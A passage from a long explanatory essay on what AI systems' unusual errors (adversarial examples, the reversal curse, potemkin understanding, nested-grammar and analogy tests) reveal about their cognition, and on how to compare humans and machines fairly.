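# What nonhuman errors reveal about how AI systems think

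## How errors are used to study minds, and what makes an error nonhuman

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems make some mistakes that people seldom make. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and computer science study these mistakes for clues about how the systems work and how closely that resembles human thought. They try to infer the process behind a wrong answer from the answer itself.

In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition system of the time, then labelled the panda a gibbon with high confidence. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to name the parents of a thousand celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When given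 the parent and asked for the famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Cruise when asked who her son was.

Both systems are now history, but newer ones have oddities of their own. In November 2026 Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, published 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. (The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one model had failed, so the scores describe known weak spots and not everyday use.)

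### What psychologists learn from mistakes

A three-year-old who says "goed" has probably never heard an adult use the word, so the child must have picked up a rule, "add -ed for the past", and applied it to an irregular verb. The mistake is more informative than a correct answer like "walked", which could have come from either the rule or memory.

Visual illusions work in a similar way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards, and the line with the open fins looks longer. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) report one explanation in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, which is that people who live among boxy buildings learn to expect corners and read the fins as cues to depth, a habit that usually improves perception but misleads them on an unusual drawing. Illusions can also help locate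 a process in the brain. If an effect picked up by one eye carries over to the other, its source must lie beyond the point where the two eyes' signals merge. Wiyatno and colleagues see a parallel between illusions and adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered or built to make a model err, often through changes people barely notice.

But the same mistake can have more than one cause. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of adults who occasionally say "I swimmed". Nobody concludes that they don't know the past tense of "swim". The error looks like the child's "goed", but it is only a slip. Cognitive scientists handle such cases with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system can compute under suitable conditions, and performance, which is what it does in a given test. A competent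 system can fail because of an auxiliary factor, which is a demand or limit of the test that is separate from the ability in question.

Firestone gives two cases with opposite outcomes. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists staged small puppet shows, babies stared longer at an object that floated without support, which suggests that they expected it to drop. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. The other case is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised in a human household. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught Nim American Sign Language, but he never acquired its grammar. Because he failed even when he didn't have to speak, it was safer to conclude that he lacked the ability.

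The distinction can be abused, since an experimenter can stretch "suitable conditions" until they all but supply the answer, but it is hard to do without. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that each depend on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers to prompt calculation. The best of 12 language models identified the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases. When asked about the underlying fact without the task, the models could often supply it, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the models fail to use the knowledge rather than lack it. However, their follow-up drew on replies in which a model had mentioned the problem and then gone ahead anyway, so it is weaker evidence about replies that never mentioned the problem.

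### When an error counts as nonhuman

Calling an error nonhuman is a claim about people as well as machines, so it needs data from people. In February 2026 a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants their car washed should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres from home. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked each model once, and 42 chose walking, which leaves the car at home. A polling company then gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. More than a quarter of the people therefore made the same error, although some of them may have tapped a button without reading closely.

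*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests people and models on picture puzzles, such as following one rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model scored 10.6%. With so few participants, the human average is rough, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter.

A system's error pattern is the set of items it gets wrong, together with the answers it gives instead. Two systems can fail equally often and have completely different error patterns, so error rates are only part of the comparison.

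### The systems in outline

Nearly all the systems discussed here are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process with more examples. The final values of the weights store what the network has learned.

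An image classifier takes the brightness and colour values of an image's pixels and scores each label on a fixed list. To make the classifier label the panda a gibbon, Goodfellow and colleagues used the same calculation as in training, but kept the weights fixed and changed the pixels slightly in whichever direction increased the error.

A language model receives text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its basic training objective is to predict the next token, and it writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. It can draw on facts stored in its weights during training or facts in the prompt, the text the user has just supplied. Berglund and colleagues found that models that could not reverse a fact from their training had no trouble reversing one in the prompt.

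Vision-language models take images and text together and answer in text. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, current models encode the image once, as a fixed sequence of visual tokens, whereas a person's eyes keep returning to the scene. The model may still shift its attention among those tokens as it writes. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps help much more with text and symbols than with pictures, according to Kelly and colleagues.

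### Five places where a difference may lie

When a machine and a person answer the same item differently, the difference may come from any one or more of five sources.

- Input format is the form in which the item arrives. Human sight is sharp only at the centre of gaze, while a classifier may receive an image that is equally sharp all over. A language model receives tokens where a reader sees letters.
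- Training diet and objective are the data a system learned from, with their order and quality, and the quantity that training improved. A child learns words while handling things and talking to people. A language model learns them by predicting text.
- Learned representations are the internal features a system ends up using. Given a cat's outline filled in with elephant skin, many classifiers answer "elephant", and people answer "cat".
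- Architecture is the fixed layout of the computation, for instance whether signals pass through it once or loop back.
- Test conditions include the time allowed, the instructions and the permitted answers. A classifier must pick from its list of labels, and a person can usually use any word.

People who call a machine's thinking alien are usually referring to its representations or its architecture, which together can be called its structure. Input format and test conditions are circumstances in which that structure operates. Training data and objectives are harder to classify, because they lie outside the finished system but shape its representations. Much of the disagreement about nonhuman errors is over whether to count training data and objectives as structure or as circumstances.

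### How much a single error proves

An error supports the hypothesis of different structure only so far as it is likelier on that hypothesis than on the rival one, that the structure is similar and the conditions differ. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(error | different structure) ÷ P(error | similar structure, different conditions)

Multiplying the prior odds of different structure by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the error. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, however bizarre the error looks.

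Suppose a model chooses to walk to the car wash, and that a system which goes by distance and mostly ignores the purpose of the trip would do so 90% of the time. For a system that decides as people do, a starting estimate is 28.5%, the share of people in the poll who chose walking. The first system is then about 3.2 times as likely to choose walking (0.90 ÷ 0.285), so someone who began at even odds should now put the probability that the model's structure differs from a person's at about 76%. Now suppose that some feature of the test handicaps models, such as default settings that cut their reasoning short, and that a humanlike system under that handicap would choose walking 60% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability to 60%. The two calculations differ only in the estimate of how often a humanlike system would make the error under the machine's conditions, which is usually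 the hardest estimate to get.

Repeating a question adds less evidence than one might expect. In Wunderlich's test, 33 of the 53 models failed on all ten repeats. But a system that misses the point of a question, for whatever reason, will tend to miss it again when the wording is the same, so ten failures amount to far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

It is more useful to find a second question for which the hypotheses predict different answers. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this by pairing each problem with a nearly identical one that lacks the hidden requirement. For example, somebody who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. A model that takes account of why the car matters should switch its answer, while a model that habitually recommends the cautious option (here, driving) should not. Across 100 validated pairs, human raters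 chose the cautious option in 96.5% of cases where the requirement held and 9.8% where it did not. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in 100% and 18%, respectively. It ranked first of ten models on ordinary accuracy but fourth on the paired score. DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly more selective than the raters, and the other nine models were less selective.

Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose weights are public. In all seven, the preference for walking declined with distance along much the same curve whether the errand was a car wash or a coffee. The car wash only shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. One of the seven, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving to the car wash, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Correct answers therefore need the same scrutiny as errors. The curves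 are good evidence about how these models decide, but finding out whether people decide differently would require giving people the same test. Since 28.5% of people chose to walk, we cannot assume that distance would have no effect on their choices.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a way to compare whole sets of errors. Two observers, human or machine, classify the same images, and the researcher counts how often they agree in the sense of both being right or both being wrong. Some agreement is bound to occur by chance, because two accurate observers will both be right most of the time. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors fall independently, then

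expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond that level as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, they should agree on 68% of images (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Each observer misses 20 out of 100 images, and their actual agreement depends on how many of those misses they share.

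| Images that both miss | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

All four rows describe observers with identical accuracy. For such pairs, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ as the share of responses that one observer would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the overlap. A κ of 0.5 corresponds to copying half of the responses.

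κ is harder to interpret when the two observers differ in accuracy. If one is 95% accurate and the other 60%, κ cannot exceed about 0.15, even if the better observer errs only where the weaker one does. If one observer is perfect and the other is not, κ is always 0. Estimates are also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2. And κ depends only on whether each answer was right, so mistaking a panda for a gibbon counts the same as mistaking it for a bus. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and vision models, while *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which used a different task, reports values of 0.150 to 0.812 between pairs of people.

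Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. Two sorting programs can return the same list through different steps, so matching outputs do not establish matching methods. Similar errors are necessary only if the observers work under comparable conditions. The same person, for example, makes different mistakes with and without their glasses. A low κ is therefore one more observation to include in the likelihood ratio, and researchers disagree about the resulting value.

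### Four views

One view is that strange errors show missing understanding. Goodfellow and colleagues likened image classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a façade that holds up on ordinary data and fails elsewhere. Firestone argues that many comparisons are unfair because people and machines have in effect sat different tests. Others hold that AI systems are competent in a different way, relying on patterns that predict the right answer but that people do not use. A fourth view is that a system's errors follow from the data it learned from and the objective its developers chose.

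## The view that strange errors show missing understanding

On this view, a strange error reveals that a system's earlier successes had the wrong cause. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but had learned to read the questioner's body language. No number of correct answers could have revealed this, so he had to be tested with a questioner who didn't know the answer. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues that machine-learning systems likewise often get the right answer for the wrong reason.

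### Right answers for the wrong reason

The "Potemkin village" charge follows the same reasoning. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has not learned "the true underlying concepts" that determine the correct label if changes too small to see can make it label a panda as a gibbon. But they were criticising how networks are trained, and thought the fault could be fixed. In the same paper they call criticism of deep networks for this weakness "somewhat misguided", because such networks can in principle resist these changes but standard training doesn't require them to. When they added altered images to the training of a network that reads handwritten digits, its error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though it still made its remaining errors with high confidence.

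Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, made this charge against a system that plays video games. DeepMind had trained a network on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. According to a widely shared video, the network realised that the best tactic was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Researchers at the company Vicarious then tried a more efficient successor on slightly changed versions of the game. It failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen, changes that should hardly trouble a player who knows what a paddle and a wall are. Marcus calls the video's description an overattribution, a term from research on animal minds for crediting a creature with a concept when something simpler explains its behaviour. These game-playing systems are now outdated, but researchers still test AI systems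 by changing a detail that should make little difference.

Another method is to test the steps an answer should depend on. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) gave vision-language models questions about physical scenes, along with five subtests of the perception and physics each question required. Models that passed all the subtests should have done much better on the main question, but the paper reports that they did only slightly better, and sometimes worse. This suggests that many of the correct answers came from shortcuts.

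In vision science, many researchers describe deep networks as the best models of human object recognition, partly because they predict people's errors on photographs better than any other model. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, reply that a network can make good predictions while working quite differently from human vision. Many features occur together in photographs, so a network and a person can rely on different features and still give the same answer. Bowers and colleagues therefore want experiments that vary one feature at a time. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a network that seemed to classify figures as well as people did. When researchers kept a figure's parts but swapped which was above and which was below, people changed their answers but the network didn't.

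Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for psychology, which researchers can extend to cover individual phenomena as they go. Even if Bowers and colleagues are right, their argument is better evidence that networks differ from people than that networks lack understanding. The network with the swapped figures had learned a rule about parts, although it was the wrong rule by human standards.

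### Potemkin understanding

An exam covers only a tiny part of what there is to know about a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is still reasonable to trust exams taken by humans, because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

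Their definition starts with all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible haikus. An interpretation f gives each string x the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which the following is true:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

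A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it interprets every string in a given test set correctly but gets at least one string outside the set wrong. Each string it gets wrong is called a potemkin.

Suppose people hold only three interpretations of "haiku": the correct 5-7-5 pattern, the 5-8-5 pattern, and any poem of three lines. Two questions are then enough to identify who has the correct one. People who expect 5-8-5 will reject a genuine haiku, and people who accept any three lines will accept a three-line poem with four syllables in each line. A model that accepts every 5-7-5 poem except those containing the letter q can pass both questions, and no examiner would think to test for its mistake.

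Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for language models if models can hold the same set of interpretations as people. This condition is stricter than necessary, since an exam can also detect misunderstandings that no person has. The problem arises only when a model passes the exam despite such a misunderstanding, so they set out to measure how often that happens.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystone and asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly. The model had to judge whether an example was genuine, write an example under set conditions, and edit an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it. In one case, GPT-4o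 explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme.

| Model | Wrong when judging | Wrong when writing | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
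| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

(The published rates for judging are twice as high, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that guessing scores 1. The table gives plain error rates.)

Some of these errors are better evidence of missing understanding than others. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, misjudged 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of those on psychological biases. Anyone can check an answer in game theory, but the "right" answer for a bias was the majority verdict of three psychologists on Reddit posts, and experts can disagree about those. The writing task added conditions such as using no pronouns, so a model could fail it while understanding the concept. Each model also wrote only one example per concept.

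The study has no human comparison either. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, although its author expects people to fail less often than the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by simulating a stricter exam, which required several correct judgements as well as the definition. Passing it was only a slightly better guide to how a model would do on ten further questions. They also give examples of failures they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they picked those examples for that purpose.

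The researchers next asked whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or no stable idea at all. Nine models wrote genuine and false examples of every concept, then judged their own examples in a separate query. The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time overall, with rates from under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, to 32% for GPT-4o. This is a problem for the formal definition, which assigns each model a single interpretation f, because a model that contradicts itself has no single f. Its errors look more like unsteady use of a concept than like an alien concept.

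In a further test, the models answered questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. After each correct answer, they wrote five related questions, answered those, and graded both their answers and versions into which they had inserted a subtle error. In 31% of cases, they rejected their own answer or accepted an altered one. For example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected that answer. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on potemkins, because the test misses any error that the model repeats when grading. But the test also counts slips in reasoning as potemkins, so the figure is a lower bound on mistakes, some of which may not come from missing concepts.

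### Related tests in 2026

Nobody appears to have rerun this benchmark on 2026 models, but other researchers have looked for similar gaps. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. They expected models to accept nearly all the correct definitions and miss many of the false ones. Instead, most of the five models they tested, which included GPT-5.2, caught the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes for invented reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to err the other way, often noticing a problem but accepting the definition anyway. These results show poor judgement about definitions, but the errors are not clearly nonhuman, since a human expert might also find fault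 with a committee's terse wording.

The gap can be much wider when a model has to use what it knows about other minds. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that on one benchmark a Llama model recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but applied that knowledge correctly only 27.5% of the time. On a second benchmark the gap never exceeded 8.5 percentage points, and on a third a Qwen model did better at a task that required applying the knowledge. Better prompts closed part of the gap.

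### From failing to lacking the concept

The argument about exams can be set out in four steps:

1. Passing an exam shows understanding only if anyone who misunderstood the subject would probably fail.
2. Examiners choose questions that catch human misunderstandings.
3. Models can misunderstand in ways that people do not, and some of these misunderstandings get past the questions.
4. So a pass that would show understanding in a person may not show it in a model.

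This is a strong argument, and it does not depend on the exact failure rates. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) states the general principle: a benchmark is not a valid test of a mechanism if a system without that mechanism can pass. But the conclusion is only that the exam is poor evidence. To conclude that models lack understanding, one needs two more steps:

5. Anyone who has a concept can apply it in simple cases, and models fail in some simple cases.
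6. So the models lack the concept.

Step 5 is a generalisation about people. If we can't interpret a machine's pass as we would a person's, we can't interpret its failure that way either. A student who can define a sonnet but can't recognise one has probably memorised the definition. A model may fail the same task for a reason that never affects students, such as the form in which it receives the text. The formal definition doesn't help, because it requires agreement with f* on every string, so an adult who once says "I swimmed" would count as having potemkin understanding of the past tense.

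In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject Goodfellow's and Marcus's versions of the inference. They argue that an egregious error shows only that a system has a blind spot, and that nobody takes optical illusions as proof that people lack general intelligence. The comparison works for isolated errors, but if a system's blind spot covers most of a concept's ordinary uses, it is hard to see how the system still has the concept.

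The inference is more convincing when a simpler rule explains a system's successes as well as its failures. The Breakout player nearly meets this condition, because a routine tied to one paddle height would win the normal game and lose the altered one. Another example involves the Rational Root Theorem, which specifies what the numerator and denominator of a fractional solution to certain equations must each divide. *CORE* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could state the theorem correctly, but when a problem swapped the numerator and denominator, the model reasoned as if they were in their usual places. A model that had learned the standard exercise but not the theorem would probably make this mistake, although a hurried student might make it too.

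A strange error is much weaker evidence of missing understanding when a hint is enough to produce the right answer. The models Wu and colleagues tested could often state the fact they had failed to use in a task, and the prompts in the study of mental states recovered some of the missing performance. A defender of the missing-understanding view can reply that using a concept unprompted is part of having it. This dispute is partly about the word "concept", but there is also a factual difference between a model that has the knowledge, which a hint can bring out, and one that lacks it and needs more training or information.

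### What the view predicts as models improve

If a model's successes don't rest on the right concepts, developers should be able to correct each known error and still find many similar ones. Improvements should carry over to tests written after the models were trained if the models are acquiring the concepts.

Marcus published lists of mistakes made by early GPT models. *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that later versions soon got most of them right. Marcus replied that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Both claims could be true. But the missing-understanding view can't be tested if every new error counts for it and no corrected error counts against it. A fairer test would compare how often successive generations of models fail on new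 questions.

In vision, Linsley and Serre (2023) report in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* that as networks become larger and more accurate, their strategies move further from those of people. This counts against the idea that higher accuracy makes networks see as people do, but as with Bowers and colleagues' examples, a different strategy may still be competent.

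Results from 2026 fit neither prediction neatly. The best models answered nearly every question in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try, although the questions were based on known failures. But Claude Fable 5 solved only 3.5% of Zhang and colleagues' picture puzzles, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models, scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. It is hard to square these results with a single verdict on whether a model "understands". A model that cannot follow a rope through a tangle may still understand game theory, and only a test of game theory can show whether it does.

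## The view that the comparison is unfair

A test can make two similar minds look different if one of them gets a harder version of the task. Those who think comparisons between people and machines are often unfair accept that the strange errors happen, but they want researchers to check the test before attributing the errors to the machine. Psychologists who study animals have the same problem. They call a comparison species-fair if it equalises the constraints on each species or allows for them.

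### Firestone's three rules

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons with machines species-fair.

- Limit machines like humans. A program that beats experts at a video game may see the whole map at once and react faster than any person could, which might explain why some of its moves look nonsensical to them. Giving it a player's view and reflexes would test this. In vision, researchers put a model of the retina in front of image classifiers, and adversarial images that fooled these classifiers also misled people who saw them briefly.
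- Limit humans like machines. When people had to label meaningless patterns from a fixed list, as classifiers do, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict.
- Fit the task to each. Nobody would pay rats in dollars to find out whether they learn from rewards as people do. Rats get water and people get money, because the same reward would test different things.

The third rule needs the most judgement because it allows the two tests to differ. Studies of how little of a picture one needs to see illustrate it best.

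### The smallest recognisable patch

In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution, step by step, until more than half of viewers could no longer name the object. Recognition dropped sharply. People could identify an aeroplane from a patch that showed its cockpit and a wheel, for example, but most failed once the patch shrank any further. The researchers measured this drop as a "recognition gap", the recognition rate for the smallest recognisable patch minus the rate for a slightly reduced version. The gap averaged 0.71 for people and only 0.14 for machine-vision systems shown the same patches. Ullman's team concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that the machines lacked.

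But the test used patches selected according to people's performance. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, selected patches according to a network's performance instead. Their program repeatedly cropped or blurred each picture and kept the version that the network recognised best. It stopped when any further crop or blur would have lowered the network's probability for the correct label below 0.5. On Ullman's photographs, the network's recognition gap was 0.99. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, also found sharp drops in recognition when they used a machine to define minimal patches.

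The search guarantees some drop because it stops when the probability crosses 0.5, but the drop need not be large. The network's probability could have fallen from 0.51 to 0.49, but it typically fell from near certainty to almost zero. The figures of 0.99 and 0.71 are not directly comparable, since one describes a single network's confidence and the other the proportion of a group who succeeded. A group's average will fall less steeply if its members stop recognizing the object at slightly different points.

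These results refute the claim that only people show a sharp drop, but they also show that people and the network needed different patches. Firestone regards this as a minor difference, like a child's preference for stickers over money, because the process of recognition could still be similar. That is a fair reply to Ullman, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a network has learned humanlike features.

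### An inflated picture of people

A comparison can also be unfair because it overestimates people. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which combines two mistakes. The first is to define an ability by how humans exercise it, such as by assuming that only animals that navigate by sight can have mental maps, when a bat might build one from echoes. The second is to imagine that people are more rational and less dependent on favourable conditions than they are. Some studies, for instance, tested children on a caregiver's lap but chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with a stranger, and attributed the difference in their scores to species.

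Buckner sees the same bias in the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people. A child who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it, because human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 images a second, and the brain may replay those views during sleep. Buckner suggests counting the episode as tens of thousands of examples rather than one. At ten views a second, a child awake for 12 hours a day would take about a month to reach 14 million views, the number of labelled pictures in ImageNet, a collection often used to train classifiers. The correction is useful but generous to the networks, since successive views of a toy are nearly identical.

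The simplest remedy is to test people on the same questions, as the car wash poll did.

### Auxiliary factors in language models

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) extend the argument to language models. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the tendency to overlook that a model may have failed because of an auxiliary factor rather than a lack of ability, and they describe three kinds of auxiliary factor.

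Task demands are extra jobs that a test imposes. For example, a researcher can test whether a model distinguishes "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied" by asking it which sentence is better and having it reply "1" or "2". But a language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so the researcher can instead check which sentence the model gives a higher probability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared these methods in 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Reading the probabilities generally produced better scores. In two of the five model families, the models did little better than chance when asked directly.

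Hu and Frank predicted that the gap would be wider for weaker models, just as awkward tests do more to hide the abilities of younger children. The prediction held for grammar, guessing the next word and analogies, but they found no significant effect on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Their result also suggests that the excuse of an awkward test should apply less as models grow. They tested models trained only to continue text, so understanding a question was probably harder for those models than for today's chatbots, which are trained to answer questions.

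Testing a language model with limited computation is like making a student do a sum without pen and paper. A standard language model passes its input through the network once for each token it writes, and some problems need more sequential steps than one pass allows. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more passes. Millière and Rathkopf also tested an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, who had to get larger jars because the *something* were too big. With few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but with more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

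Interference occurs when one mechanism in a network disrupts another. The evidence comes from small networks that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. At one stage in training, such a network already has a general method for these sums, but answers it memorised earlier still disrupt its results on new sums. Its performance improves once the memorised answers fade.

Millière and Rathkopf also describe "mechanistic chauvinism", a bias in how people judge success. It is the assumption that if a machine succeeds by a method people don't use, the method can't be general. They argue that if a model adds correctly by an unfamiliar procedure, what matters is whether the procedure works on new sums. Anthropofabulation, by contrast, concerns how people define an ability and what level of performance they expect.

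They go too far in claiming that researchers studying language models only infer incompetence from failure. The dispute about analogies described below began when psychologists inferred an ability from a model's success.

### Nested grammar

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "holds" belongs to "man" and "are" belongs to "keys", so one subject-verb pair sits inside another. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether four versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in such sentences. When the inner subject and verb were side by side, as in "the man holds", the largest version made almost no mistakes.

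Adding a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet" pushed all four versions below chance in one condition, where a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns ("The keys that the man near the cabinets..."). A score below chance means that the models tended to prefer the wrong verb, "hold", rather than just guessing. People also find the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they scored above chance in an earlier study that used Italian sentences. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the team concluded that models of this type are fundamentally limited in handling long nested structures.

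Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. He therefore gave language models a prompt with a few example sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human experiments had used. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) adds that Lampinen's large model did better than people on almost all the structures, and that a prompt with two examples contained less information than the participants' instructions.

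The examples probably didn't teach the models the grammar, since two sentences are very little to learn from and copying a pattern wouldn't explain success on deeper nesting. The retest is therefore strong evidence against a fundamental limit in the models. It is weaker evidence that models know grammar better than people do. A model can retain a long sentence more easily than a person can, so people's errors may also reflect something other than a failure to know the grammar.

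### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Most people say that if abcd changes to abce, ijkl should change to ijkm. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including this one. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in *Response* (2023), wondered whether the model was reproducing its training data, so they retested it with a made-up alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this more systematically by moving between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replacing the letters with symbols, and showing the new order with each problem.

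On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the normal one, while the models got much worse, especially with symbols. On the most complex problems, both people and models did badly, with people getting 26% right and GPT-4 20%.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that language models make errors on problems with a shuffled alphabet because they count poorly, and these problems require converting letters into positions. They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to find the letters' positions without being told to, and did about as well as people, whereas ordinary GPT-4 did significantly worse.

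However, this experiment changed two things at once. Webb and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer, but the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra steps. That would still point to an auxiliary factor, but it would be limited computation rather than counting.

Lewis and Mitchell reply that a solver only has to see which letter comes next, not know that b is the sixth letter of a shuffled alphabet. When they asked GPT-4 for the next letter, it was right every time, and it was almost always right about the previous one. Millière and Rathkopf still side with Webb and colleagues, because a solver has to track how many steps to take along the alphabet. This is plausible for problems that skip a letter, but less so when the answer is the next letter.

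Trouble with counting also can't easily explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They gave people and models grids of numbers with one entry missing. GPT-4 got 81% right when the gap was in the usual place, the bottom right corner, but only 48% when it could be anywhere. People scored 72% and 77%, respectively. In a separate check, GPT-4 found the gap in all nine possible positions. A defender could suggest that a system trained to continue text is better at filling a gap at the end, but this is a second excuse, and nobody in the dispute tested it.

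Newer models have replaced GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Lewis and Mitchell did not test reasoning models. The dispute is therefore poor evidence about current systems, but it is still a good case for testing rules about when to excuse a failure.

### When an excuse is legitimate

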